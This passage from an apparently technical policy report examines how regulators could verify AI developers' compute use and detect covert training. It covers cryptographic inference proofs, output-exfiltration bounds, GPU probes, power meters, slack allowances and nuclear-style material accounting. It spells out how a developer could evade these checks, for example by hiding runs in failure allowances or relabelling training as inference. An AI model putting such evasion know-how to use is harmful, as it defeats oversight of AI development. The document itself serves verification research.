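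Cryptographic proofs could replace the re-running. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a developer commits to a particular model and can then prove that this model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. They would have the same weakness as re-running, because identifying the model doesn't identify the customer. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) also notes that a "hollow" model can pass an earlier type of proof using little compute, so a valid proof may not show that the developer used the compute it declared.

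### Limiting what can leave

An inspector can also try to make hidden work useless. Rollouts have to reach the chips that update the weights, and the new weights have to reach the chips that run the agent. If those chips are in different clusters, a lot of data has to travel between them.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes isolating the developer's computers so that all their traffic passes through a device that the verifier has installed. The device records cryptographic commitments to the encrypted traffic. From time to time the verifier picks an output at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it well. The information left unexplained by a token that the computation predicted with probability p is

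unexplained information = −log₂ p bits.

A token predicted with 99% probability leaves about 0.015 bits unexplained, while one predicted with 50% probability leaves one bit. Fewer unexplained bits leave less room for the results of undeclared work.

If a model chooses each token from a list of 131,072, a token can carry at most 17 bits, and DeepSeek's 168 billion output tokens a day could carry up to 357 GB. The example run generated 10 million rollouts of 50,000 tokens each, which would take up 125 GB if each token compressed to 2 bits.

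| Share of output information left unexplained | Room for hidden data per day | Time for 125 GB to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.8 GB | 70 days |
| 0.01% | 36 MB | Almost 10 years |

The first row uses the limit from the 2025 tests. The second uses a target from *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, which argues that recomputation would have to cut the capacity for hidden data to below 0.01% to stop covert rollouts from leaving through monitored links. If the two percentages measure the same thing, the tested method was about 50 times too weak. At a fixed percentage, the amount of data that could be hidden also grows with the number of tokens, so a developer with more customers would need a lower limit.

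The ICML paper offers three ways to recompute an output without exposing secrets. The developer could do it inside an enclosure the verifier controls, the verifier could do it inside an enclosure the developer controls, or the developer could supply a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a claim without revealing the data behind it. The paper includes a plan for a prototype but no measurements, so nobody knows yet what the complete system would cost or how often it would raise a false alarm.

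*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design for the recording device. The device sits on every link between a data centre and the outside world. It scrubs the technical fields and timing of each message, which could otherwise carry hidden information. As in *A System Overview*, the verifier receives only hashes and can later ask the developer for the originals. The developer gets a copy of the hashes to check that nothing else is leaking out.

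Cankaya and colleagues want the design to work for data centres with 100,000 accelerators or more. They expect a demonstration device to use relatively cheap parts and cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Storage would be a larger burden. When a service sends an answer one token at a time, each token can come with about 200 bytes of packaging. At DeepSeek's volume, the packaging alone would fill 34 terabytes a day, or about 12,000 terabytes a year. The developer would also have to keep the prompts and answers for as long as the agreement required, which would break its promise to zero-retention customers. The goal in *A System Overview* is to keep the cost of adding verification to an existing data centre below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

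The recording device works only if guards and inspections ensure that no cable or radio link bypasses it. It also doesn't stop undeclared work from running inside the data centre. If the same cluster generated the rollouts and updated the weights, the traffic crossing the boundary might look normal until somebody tried to use the new model elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues suggest extra taps on the links between servers, which could capture the numbers that chips exchange during a computation. Those taps would be better able to detect weight updates.

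### Probing the chips

Monfared and colleagues tested ways to measure whether a GPU is busy when the inspector trusts neither the GPU nor the computer that controls it. The inspector sends the chip a fresh puzzle, such as a large matrix multiplication, and times the response. A correct answer within the expected time suggests that the chip had spare capacity, while a late one suggests that other work was competing for it or that the puzzle went to a different machine. In a separate test, the inspector requests hashes of data that should be in the chip's own memory. If the data is elsewhere, fetching it takes measurably longer.

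These probes could expose a chip that the developer had falsely reported as idle. They are much less useful for checking what kind of work a busy chip is doing, because a customer's request and a rollout would both delay the answer. Monfared and colleagues call the measurements heuristic indicators of use, not proofs. The probes also take compute away from real work, and puzzles that require searching through many possible answers add considerable power use and heat. Probes based on matrix multiplication are more efficient because the chips are built for it.

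A power meter outside the chip is harder to tamper with, but Kimpson and colleagues show that it can establish little about a developer who is trying to hide computation. They calculated the largest amount of hidden computation that a power reading can't rule out, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the declared number format. Using measurements from Nvidia A100s, they got 1.16 in the worst case. The fraction can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A power reading can't rule out more because the energy an operation uses varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings, none of which the meter records.

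Their calculation is deliberately cautious and may overstate what a real chip could hide, though one energy-matched schedule still hid at least 0.41. With extra restrictions on the developer and the ability to re-run its declared work, the limit fell to 0.059. If the same fraction applied to OpenAI's estimated 1.743 million H100e, about 103,000 H100e could be doing hidden work, nearly 13 times what a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs. The calculation covers only how much extra work ran, not whether it was training. Software that tries to classify workloads from chip readings could help determine that, but Kimpson and colleagues report that existing classifiers lose accuracy when the operator disguises the work.

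### Rules that permit only inference

A regulator could avoid many of these questions by banning training on the monitored chips. Any weight update would then break the rule, so nobody would need to decide what it was for. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, uses "inference-only verification" to mean checking that monitored compute only runs permitted models. "Training verification" would allow some training and check that it stayed within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of FLOP.

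Lui reports growing interest in starting verification with inference. AI 2040, the project behind Plan A, recommends inference-only verification first and verified training later. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* lists "only being used for inference and not training" among the claims about compute that verification could make provable. An inspector can check inference in small pieces, by re-running one answer from a known model. To check a training run, the inspector has to establish how thousands of connected steps changed the model and whether the rules allowed them. Inference-only checks could also make a pause on training less expensive. David (in Somerville) argues that such tools would let data centres turn back on after a treaty had shut them down.

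Lui warns against putting all or most technical and political bets on this approach, but doesn't call it useless or recommend going straight to training verification. Reinforcement learning is a good reason to take the warning seriously, because an inference-only rule might appear to permit generating rollouts, and the rest of the example run would occupy just 210 H100s for six weeks. The rule would therefore need tight limits on what leaves the monitored chips and a search for unmonitored clusters far smaller than the ones Baker and colleagues had in mind.

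Stronger versions of the rule might be enough for a temporary pause. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, so that a newly trained model would be erased before the developer could finish copying it to the computers that serve it. It judges that either this or the 0.01% limit on hidden data would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses that developers would need at least a year to find a way round them. That guess assumes that AI itself doesn't rapidly speed up research, though preventing such a speed-up is one purpose of a pause.

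A ban on training is also much broader than many regulators would want. A developer with permission to train protein models, for example, couldn't do so on chips under an inference-only rule. The regulator would have to exempt some chips and then find another way to check whether they were training agents. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that cryptographic proofs could eventually be used to check training directly. They also say that no technical method for verifying training exists yet, so current rules based on training compute depend on developers' own reports.

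## Allowing for idle chips, failed runs and research experiments

Even an honest developer has chip-hours that served no customer and trained no released model. Racks wait for testing, chips break, and researchers give up on ideas. An investigator has to allow for these chip-hours before treating a residual as suspicious, but a developer could hide training within any allowance. In Dean and Larsen's example, 7% of compute sits idle, which is about 15 times the 0.46% of an OpenAI-sized fleet that a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take.

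### Reserved, switched on, busy and efficient

Suppose a developer rents 1,000 H100s for a day. The cloud bill shows 24,000 GPU-hours whether or not the chips were used. A power meter shows that the chips were on and roughly how busy they were. To find out how efficiently they worked, an auditor also needs the model's size and the number of tokens it processed.

Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a study of Google's TPUs, separate these losses by multiplying three ratios:

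productive share = scheduling goodput × runtime goodput × program goodput

Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's time in which a job has all the chips it needs. Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which the job makes progress and saves it. Program goodput is the ideal time for the computation divided by the actual time. If the three were 95%, 90% and 40%, the fleet would deliver about 34% of its theoretical output, though the bill would include every hour.

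At Google, scheduling goodput was above 95% for jobs of every size. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) reports lower occupancy at Meta, where two clusters with 24,000 A100s averaged 83% and 85% over 11 months, even though Meta had plenty of work for the idle chips. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that idle GPUs at Alibaba were often hard to use because they were scattered across machines, short of matching processors or reserved.

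A chip assigned to a job may still be idle. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports readings taken every second for 31 days from 756 GPUs in an academic cluster. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the GPUs were active 61% of the time. They had no program loaded 24% of the time, and for the other 15% they had one loaded but did almost nothing. One L40S chip drew about 110 W when idle with a program loaded, compared with 35 W with none loaded. Academic clusters run a wider mix of jobs than most companies do, so these percentages are a poor guide to how a frontier developer's chips spend their time.

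A busy chip can still run far below its peak speed. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan where the chips' own counters showed median utilisation of 98.4% in training jobs on 17 to 32 servers. In a training benchmark on the same cluster, the chips reached only 36% to 41% of their peak arithmetic speed. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reports that an internal memo put this figure at about 11% for xAI, which has around 500,000 GPUs.

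An account kept in GPU-hours needs no allowance for inefficiency, because each hour counts the same however much computation the chip does in it. But a developer could understate its utilisation to inflate the GPU-hours it declares for training, and cite xAI's 11% as a precedent. A run at 11% utilisation takes 3.6 times as many GPU-hours as the same run at 40%.

### New racks, spares and repairs

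Engineers have to test new racks before anyone can use them. In a fleet that quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, two weeks of testing per rack would keep about 5% of the chips out of use. If an analyst has already subtracted these chips for deployment lag, subtracting them again here would double-count them. The dates of each rack's acceptance test and first job would show how long it was actually out of use.

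Hot spares are working machines that stand ready to replace broken ones, and a large training run needs few of them. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, set the number of spares to cover 99% of cases, which meant 2 spares (1.6%) for a job on 128 machines and 4 (0.4%) for a job on 1,024. The spares stay at low power until the software activates them, so a meter could confirm that they are idle. If a developer claimed that 5% of a large cluster was spares, an auditor should ask why. One legitimate reason, which Wongpanich and colleagues note, is that operators sometimes keep machines underused so that urgent jobs can start quickly.

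Repairs are harder to predict. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many repairs requiring the vendor. If 2% of machines failed each month and each was out for a day, less than 0.1% would be out at any time, but the share would rise to 2.3% if 5% failed and each was out for two weeks. Both quick and slow repairs occurred at *SAKURAONE*, where restarting a machine fixed 10 of 21 faults, while three required replacement parts that took days to weeks to arrive. The vendor's repair tickets, with serial numbers, would be good evidence because they come from outside the developer.

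### Failures and restarts

In most large training runs, thousands of chips work in step, so one failure stops them all. The software replaces the broken machine, loads the last saved copy of the model (a checkpoint) and repeats the work done since that copy was saved. Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s over 54 days in 2024, and *Mycroft* (2025) reports 419 interruptions, or about one every three hours.

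Developers have since become good at recovering from interruptions. Wan and colleagues report that a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs spent up to 97% of its time productively. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives 95% to 97% for a Meta run on 32,000 GPUs. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions in the Meta run, and server maintenance caused 6%.

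Training runs lost much more of their time to failures when scaled up to about 100,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers expected a failure every 18 minutes and needed up to 10 minutes to recover, leaving 8 productive minutes out of 18, or 44%. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a lower failure rate of one every 30 minutes, which would give 67% with the same recovery time. Meta then raised the productive share to 80% by dividing the chips into groups, so that a failure stops only one group.

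A developer could use the improved method but report losses typical of the old one. A run that spends 80% of its time on productive training needs only 55% of the hours it would need at 44%. On 100,000 H100s over three months, the false report would free the equivalent of 45,000 chips, more than the 32,000 that a hidden 10²⁶ FLOP run would require.

Kokolis and colleagues give a formula that an auditor could use to test such a report. For a long, high-priority run, it is roughly

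productive share = (1 − f × (s + c ÷ 2)) ÷ (1 + w ÷ c)

Here f is the number of failures per day, s is the time to restart, c is the interval between checkpoints and w is the time training pauses to save each checkpoint, with all times in days. The formula uses half of c because a failure destroys half an interval's work on average.

At the higher of Meta's two failure rates, a job on 8,000 GPUs would fail 6.5 times a day. If restarting and saving a checkpoint each took five minutes, the best interval between checkpoints would be 47 minutes, and 79% of the job's time would be productive. If saving took five seconds instead, the developer could save every six minutes and raise that share to 95%. The auditor therefore needs measured save times as well as a list of failures. A power meter can help check the list, because power should dip across the whole cluster when a run whose GPUs work in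 step stops.

A failing job can also waste compute by displacing other jobs. At Meta, one 1,024-GPU job failed and restarted 35 times, pushing out other jobs 548 times. On the larger of the two clusters, displaced jobs accounted for 16% of the compute lost to hardware failures. An auditor who looked only at the failed job's log would allow too little for lost compute.

### Runs that stop early

A scheduler (the software that assigns chips to jobs) labels each job with how it ended, but these labels are a poor measure of waste. During three months of language-model training at *SAKURAONE*, failed jobs took only 0.3% of GPU time, while jobs that users cancelled took 73.5%. The researchers had set generous time limits and cancelled runs once the model had converged or further training seemed pointless. An auditor who treated every cancelled job as waste would therefore have included successful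 training.

A developer could exploit the label by training an agent, saving the weights and cancelling the job just before the end. According to Khatri and colleagues' curve, it could stop well short of the ceiling and keep most of the gain. The label is therefore less useful evidence than whether the developer kept the last checkpoint and whether any later job loaded it.

Restarts also make the records confusing. Wan and colleagues describe a job on 1,000 GPUs that consisted of 28 separate runs in ten days, partly because engineers repeatedly stopped it to change the training method. Across ByteDance's platform, staff made 9,582 such manual restarts in three months. Unless the log links the runs that belong to the same job, an auditor would see what looks like a long list of abandoned runs.

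### Chips waiting for customers

A developer that serves customers needs enough chips for the busiest hour. A lot of that capacity can go to waste at quieter times unless the developer uses the spare chips for research, as DeepSeek did. Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns derived from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Azure on a group of GPUs. Chips that had a model loaded but no requests to process consumed between 7% and 65% of the energy. The test used a small, old model, and the number of GPUs couldn't shrink at quiet times, so the top of that range is probably too high for a well-run service.

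Hourly records of requests and active chips would narrow the allowance. Memory use is a poor substitute because a chip with half-empty memory can still be fully occupied with arithmetic. *Harvest* (2026) cites a cluster serving only inference whose GPUs used 43% of their memory on average, but that figure doesn't show how busy the chips were.

### Research that never becomes a product

Experiments take far more compute than any of these. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models.

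The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents included a projection for the last quarter and listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion for research. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share for final runs about 8%.

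GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the $500 million. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The middle of those ranges gives roughly $400 million, and the extremes give $130 million and $1.2 billion. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the FLOP and converted it into a cost. Even the highest figure for GPT-4.5 would leave most of the R&D compute for other work.

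That other work included experiments at various scales, making synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released. Epoch AI got the 90% by subtracting the final runs from the total, not by measuring the other work directly, so the figure is itself a residual and would have included a covert agent project. Even at $3 an hour per chip, $4.5 billion would rent 171,000 H100s for a year, enough for 21 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP.

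Later evidence suggests that OpenAI was not unusual. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applied a similar method to two Chinese developers that had disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of that spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to 12.2% if that model's family is excluded.

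Denain and Wu expected developers behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. Denain and Wu also note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, since researchers spend time debugging and waiting between jobs. Experiments therefore probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending.

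There is no such breakdown for Anthropic. Epoch AI treats the $4.1 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on training models in 2025 as its R&D compute spending. If final runs accounted for 10% to 23% of that, as at the other three companies, $3.2–3.7 billion went to other research.

The table shows how much compute each kind of slack would represent, at the same proportion, in a fleet of 1.743 million H100e, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. The last row assumes that half the fleet is used for R&D, as in 2025, and that 90% of R&D compute goes to work other than final runs, as in 2024.

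| Slack | Share of fleet | H100e | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spares for a very large run (Wan and colleagues) | 0.4% | 7,000 | 0.9 |
| Failures and restarts on 32,000 GPUs (Salpekar and colleagues) | 3–5% | 52,000–87,000 | 7–11 |
| All idle compute (Dean and Larsen's example) | 7% | 122,000 | 15 |
| Chips with no job (Kokolis and colleagues) | 15–17% | 261,000–296,000 | 33–37 |
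| Research other than final runs (Epoch AI) | 45% | 784,000 | 98 |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. Only the allowance for spares is too small to hold a 10²⁶ FLOP run.

### Tighter allowances and their costs

A regulator could set a fixed allowance, such as 7% for idle compute. This would be easy to administer, but a developer with only 3% of its chips idle could use the other 4% for hidden work, or 70,000 H100e in a fleet the size of OpenAI's. A fixed limit would also wrongly flag honest developers with new clusters, which can have more faults early on. At *SAKURAONE*, 13 of the 21 faults came in the first month of full operation. A better rule would set a low allowance for each kind of slack and let developers exceed it if they can produce repair tickets or restart logs.

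Keeping detailed job logs would take little computing. Lei and colleagues' monitoring software used less than 0.05% of a server's processor time and produced 20 to 100 MB of data per server per day. If OpenAI's fleet consisted entirely of eight-chip H100 servers, it would produce 4 to 22 terabytes of logs a day. The logs would show whether chips in a supposedly stalled job were actually working, provided that the developer hadn't tampered with the software. Loss of secrecy is a bigger problem than the computing required, because a list of experiments reveals what a developer is working on.

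An auditor could spare most researchers by examining only large jobs. At *SAKURAONE*, jobs on 17 or more servers were 3.3% of all jobs but used 73.3% of the GPU time. At Meta, over 90% of jobs fitted within one server and used less than 10% of the GPU time. But a developer can split rollout generation into thousands of single-server jobs. If small jobs were exempt and used 10% of an OpenAI-sized fleet, they could hide about 22 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each per year. The exemption would need to limit each project's total hours as well as the size of each job.

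For unfinished runs above a certain size, a regulator could require the developer to keep the last checkpoint and record why the run stopped. Auditors could then test a random sample of the saved models for agent skills. Checkpoints often take up terabytes, so storage would cost money, but honest researchers could work much as before. Requiring developers to delete the weights of abandoned runs would do more harm, since researchers may want to return to those runs. A quota on cancelled runs would be worse still, because it would encourage researchers to let hopeless runs finish.

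Rules on how developers divide their compute can also leave chips idle. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses requiring companies to use a minimum share of their compute for outside customers. If the minimum were 100%, any chips that customers didn't need would have to sit idle, and inspectors would have many more idle chips to check.

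## Error bars and the smallest gap they can reveal

An outsider using Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute could reliably detect a gap in the accounts only if it was at least about 0.94 million H100e, more than half the fleet. But a year-long run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only 8,000 H100e. Nuclear inspectors have spent decades looking for small losses of plutonium in large plants, and their statistical methods can be used to explain this threshold and find ways to lower it.

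### Five estimates

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute that the five largest US developers were using at the end of 2025, in millions of H100e.

| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval | Width of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 0.94 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 1.54 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 0.88 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 1.03 |
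| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.15 |

According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026), the intervals come from simulations that repeatedly draw a value for each uncertain input and calculate the total. Each interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of those totals. Choosing the input ranges involves some guesswork, so the intervals describe how unsure Epoch AI is, which may differ from how wrong its estimates are.

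SpaceXAI's interval is narrow because SpaceX has published chip counts for its Colossus sites. In its documentation, Epoch AI gives a slightly higher estimate of 635,000 H100e and treats 554,000 of them as certain. An investigator who suspected SpaceX of hiding chips would need a much wider interval.

### When two routes agree

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's compute from both electrical power and cloud spending. The table shows the results in millions of H100e, with 90% intervals.

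| Date | From power | From cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 0.384 (0.276–0.485) | 0.506 (0.297–0.773) |
| End of 2025 | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | 1.64 (1.14–2.41) |

The 2024 estimates differ by 122,000 H100e, enough for 15 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP a year. To judge whether that is a contradiction, an analyst needs the standard error, which measures the typical size of an error. If errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval is 3.29 standard errors wide. The standard errors for 2024 are therefore about 64,000 for power and 145,000 for spending. If the two errors are independent, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of

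√(64,000² + 145,000²) ≈ 158,000.

The difference of 122,000 is well within the uncertainty, so the two estimates are compatible. Epoch AI prefers the power estimate because the spending estimate takes more assumptions to convert yearly totals into a rate on 31 December.

The two 2025 estimates differ by 0.10 million, and the standard error of the difference is 0.48 million. If their errors were independent, the estimates would be this close only about one time in six. This could easily be luck, but the two routes may also share some of their errors.

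Both estimates start from figures that probably originated with OpenAI. If the company left some chips out of its power total and their cost out of its cloud spending, the two estimates would agree, but both would be too low. Both also depend on which Nvidia chips OpenAI rents. If OpenAI's spending made the facility-power reading of its gigawatts look surprisingly low, the spending estimate has already influenced the power estimate and can't independently confirm it.

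The five developers' estimates are linked in similar ways. Epoch AI's model of Anthropic uses the mix of Nvidia chips from its model of OpenAI, and its guess at DeepMind's share of Google's cloud rests partly on its estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI also uses the same range of deployment lags for OpenAI, Google and Meta. If chips took longer to install than Epoch AI assumes, all three estimates would be too high.

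The two routes disagree for Anthropic, whose reported spending was 42% of OpenAI's but whose estimated power was about 75% of OpenAI's. If Anthropic's spending grew smoothly, it reached about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. Renting 1.19 million H100e on that budget would require a price of only $1.03 per H100e-hour. At $1.45, the middle of the 2025 survey range, Anthropic could have rented about 850,000, which is at the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

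Anthropic's cheaper chips could explain such a low price, or OpenAI's memo may have overstated Anthropic's capacity. The two explanations give estimates that differ by 340,000 H100e, so an analyst who picked the wrong one could report a large residual for an honest company.

### How nuclear inspectors handle missing material

Plants that process plutonium have a similar problem. Powder and liquid move through pipes and tanks, every measurement has some error, and the books never balance exactly. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, which inspects civil nuclear plants, calls the difference material unaccounted for (MUF):

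MUF = starting stock + additions − removals − ending stock

Where a plant handles only countable items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the IAEA expects material unaccounted for (MUF) to be zero and investigates anything else. Where it handles loose material, such as powder, inspectors expect some MUF and ask whether measurement error can explain it. Inspectors can count chips and check them against a list of serial numbers, but GPU-hours are more like loose material, so some discrepancy is expected from measurement error alone.

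The inspector can make two kinds of mistake. A false alarm means concluding that material is missing when none is, and a missed diversion means accepting the records when someone has taken material. Raising the alarm threshold makes false alarms rarer but missed diversions more common.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a standard that the IAEA used in the past, with 5% false alarms and a 95% chance of detection. An honest plant's MUF will exceed 1.645 standard errors 5% of the time, so that is where the alarm level goes. A real loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the alarm level to set off the alarm 95% of the time:

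smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × standard error

For the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, a standard error of 1% meant that the smallest detectable loss was 246 kg of plutonium a year. That is about 30 times the IAEA's detection goal of 8 kg, which is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb.

Another Japanese plant, the Plutonium Fuel Production Facility at Tokai, shows how hard it can be to explain a gap. By 1994 its MUF had grown to about 69 kg. Soon after the plant opened, the operator had noticed powder sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets where staff handle plutonium, and had installed instruments to measure it in place. Those measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%. Even if all 69 kg was stuck in the gloveboxes, the measured amount would be uncertain by about 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that 8 kg had gone elsewhere.

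The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator refused until a campaign group made the dispute public. The operator then spent $100 million removing, cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg, so the MUF could still have been more than 8 kg.

The plutonium was still there to find, but an investigator can't measure last quarter's GPU-hours after the fact and has to depend on whatever records the developer kept at the time.

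### The smallest detectable gap

For OpenAI, the interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million H100e implies a standard error of about 0.29 million. The alarm level is 0.47 million and the smallest detectable gap is 0.94 million. This is the same as the width of the 90% interval, because both equal 3.29 standard errors. The last column of the first table therefore gives the smallest detectable gap for each of the five developers. For Meta, it is larger than the central estimate of the lab's entire compute. (The bell curve is only a rough fit for Meta and DeepMind, whose intervals stretch further upwards than downwards.)

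The table below shows an outsider's chance of noticing various amounts of hidden compute in a fleet like OpenAI's, assuming declared use and slack were known exactly.

| Hidden compute (H100e) | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP per year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 8,000 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 80,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 240,000 | 30 | 21% |
| 470,000 | 59 | 50% |
| 940,000 | 118 | 95% |

A developer hiding one such run would be only slightly more likely to trigger an alarm than an honest developer. The absence of an alarm is therefore almost no evidence against a single hidden run, though it is fairly good evidence against a hidden programme that uses half the fleet.

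How much it helps to combine the power and spending estimates depends on how correlated their errors are. If the errors are independent, the best weighted average has a standard error of 0.23 million and a smallest detectable gap of 0.76 million. With a correlation of 0.5, the smallest detectable gap is 0.91 million, and adding the second estimate gains almost nothing.

A regulator would probably want a false-alarm rate below one in 20. If it tested five developers every quarter at a rate of one in 20, it would wrongly suspect one about once a year. The IAEA now generally sets the false-alarm rate at a small value, such as 1%. A 1% rate would raise the smallest detectable gap for OpenAI to 1.13 million. US rules for plants that handle weapons-usable material, in eCFR's *Material Control and Accounting of Special Nuclear Material* (1985), require an investigation when a difference exceeds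 both three standard errors and a minimum weight. With a threshold of three standard errors, the smallest detectable gap for OpenAI would be 1.33 million.

Even a well-designed alarm doesn't prove guilt. Suppose one account in 20 conceals a gap just large enough to detect. If the test flags 5% of honest accounts and misses 5% of those concealing a gap, half of all alarms would come from honest developers. If cheating were rarer, most alarms would be false.

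To detect a single 10²⁶ FLOP run, which takes 0.46% of an OpenAI-sized fleet's year, the standard error would have to be

0.46% ÷ 3.29 ≈ 0.14%.

For OpenAI, that is about 2,400 H100e for the combined errors in capacity, declared use and slack. The public estimate of capacity alone has a standard error of about 16%.

Some nuclear plants achieve this sort of precision. US rules require a standard error below 0.1% of the material that moved through the plant's accounts, and the IAEA expects 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants. But those plants weigh and sample their material with calibrated instruments. The IAEA expects 4% for scrap stores and 25% for waste stores, where the contents are hard to measure, and the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI falls between those two figures.

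### A full reconciliation

Errors in declared use and slack weaken the test further. Suppose an analyst checks a developer's account for one quarter and estimates that the developer had an average of 1 million H100e available. The developer declares 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training and research, which would occupy about 400,000 H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak. It also declares how many tokens it generated for customers, which the analyst converts into 320,000 H100e. The analyst allows another 100,000 H100e for slack.

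| Term | H100e | Standard error | Share of the residual's variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available compute | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 67% |
| Declared training and research | 400,000 | 40,000 | 11% |
| Declared inference | 320,000 | 50,000 | 17% |
| Slack | 100,000 | 30,000 | 6% |
| Residual | 180,000 | 122,000 | |

The errors don't cancel when the analyst subtracts one term from another. If they are independent, their squares add:

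√(100,000² + 40,000² + 50,000² + 30,000²) ≈ 122,000

The alarm level is 1.645 times that, or 201,000 H100e. The residual of 180,000 is below this level, so it does not trigger the alarm. An honest developer would show a residual at least this large about 7% of the time. An analyst who allowed only for the error in capacity would have set the alarm level at 164,500 and accused the developer.

But 180,000 H100e could complete five runs of 10²⁶ FLOP over the quarter. The smallest gap this test would reliably detect is 403,000 H100e, which could complete 12.

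Suppose the analyst then obtained a perfect count of the chips in use, and it confirmed the figure of 1 million. The standard error would fall to 71,000 and the alarm level to 116,000, so the same residual would now trigger an alarm. The smallest detectable gap would still be 233,000, because a perfect chip count doesn't reduce the error in the other three terms.

Declaring work in FLOP adds another error. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. If that was true of half the declared training here, and the 40% utilisation figure counts every operation, the work would have needed another 100,000 H100e and the residual would fall to 80,000. A dishonest developer could also claim to have repeated operations in runs that repeated none.

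Counting hours is therefore better than counting FLOP. Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to work out how fast a chip is computing, even with sensors beside it. One of their options is to count the hours in which chips are active. The inspector would accept an hour as accounted for only if the chips' power use or network traffic matched the pattern expected from a workload the inspector had already verified.

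Counting hours by chip type also makes some errors cancel. Suppose half of the invented fleet consists of GB200s, and each is worth 10% less than the 2.53 H100e the analyst assumes. The analyst then overstates capacity by 50,000 H100e. If the developer declares its work in GB200-hours, and declared use and slack cover 82% of those hours, the analyst also overstates declared use and slack by 41,000 H100e, so the residual is off by only 9,000. If the developer declares FLOP instead, the residual is off by the full 50,000. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* includes the same effect in its derivation for nuclear plants, where an uncorrected instrument bias partly cancels if the plant uses the same instrument to measure both the starting and the ending stock.

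All of this assumes the developer's figures are honest. The IAEA names three ways to cheat, and each has a close equivalent here. In "diversion into MUF", the plant's operator keeps truthful records and hopes that measurement error will hide the loss. The invented developer could do this by leaving 100,000 H100e of agent training in the residual, and the test would detect this about a fifth of the time.

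D is the difference between the operator's figures and the inspector's. In "diversion into D", the plant falsifies its records, and an inspector can discover this only by measuring the containers again. The equivalent here is recording agent training as customer inference, which no statistical test of the residual would reveal.

"MUF tuners" are unverified write-offs, such as waste, that a plant can use to set its material unaccounted for (MUF) to whatever value it wants. An AI developer could use supposedly failed runs in the same way.

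### Repeated accounts and growing fleets

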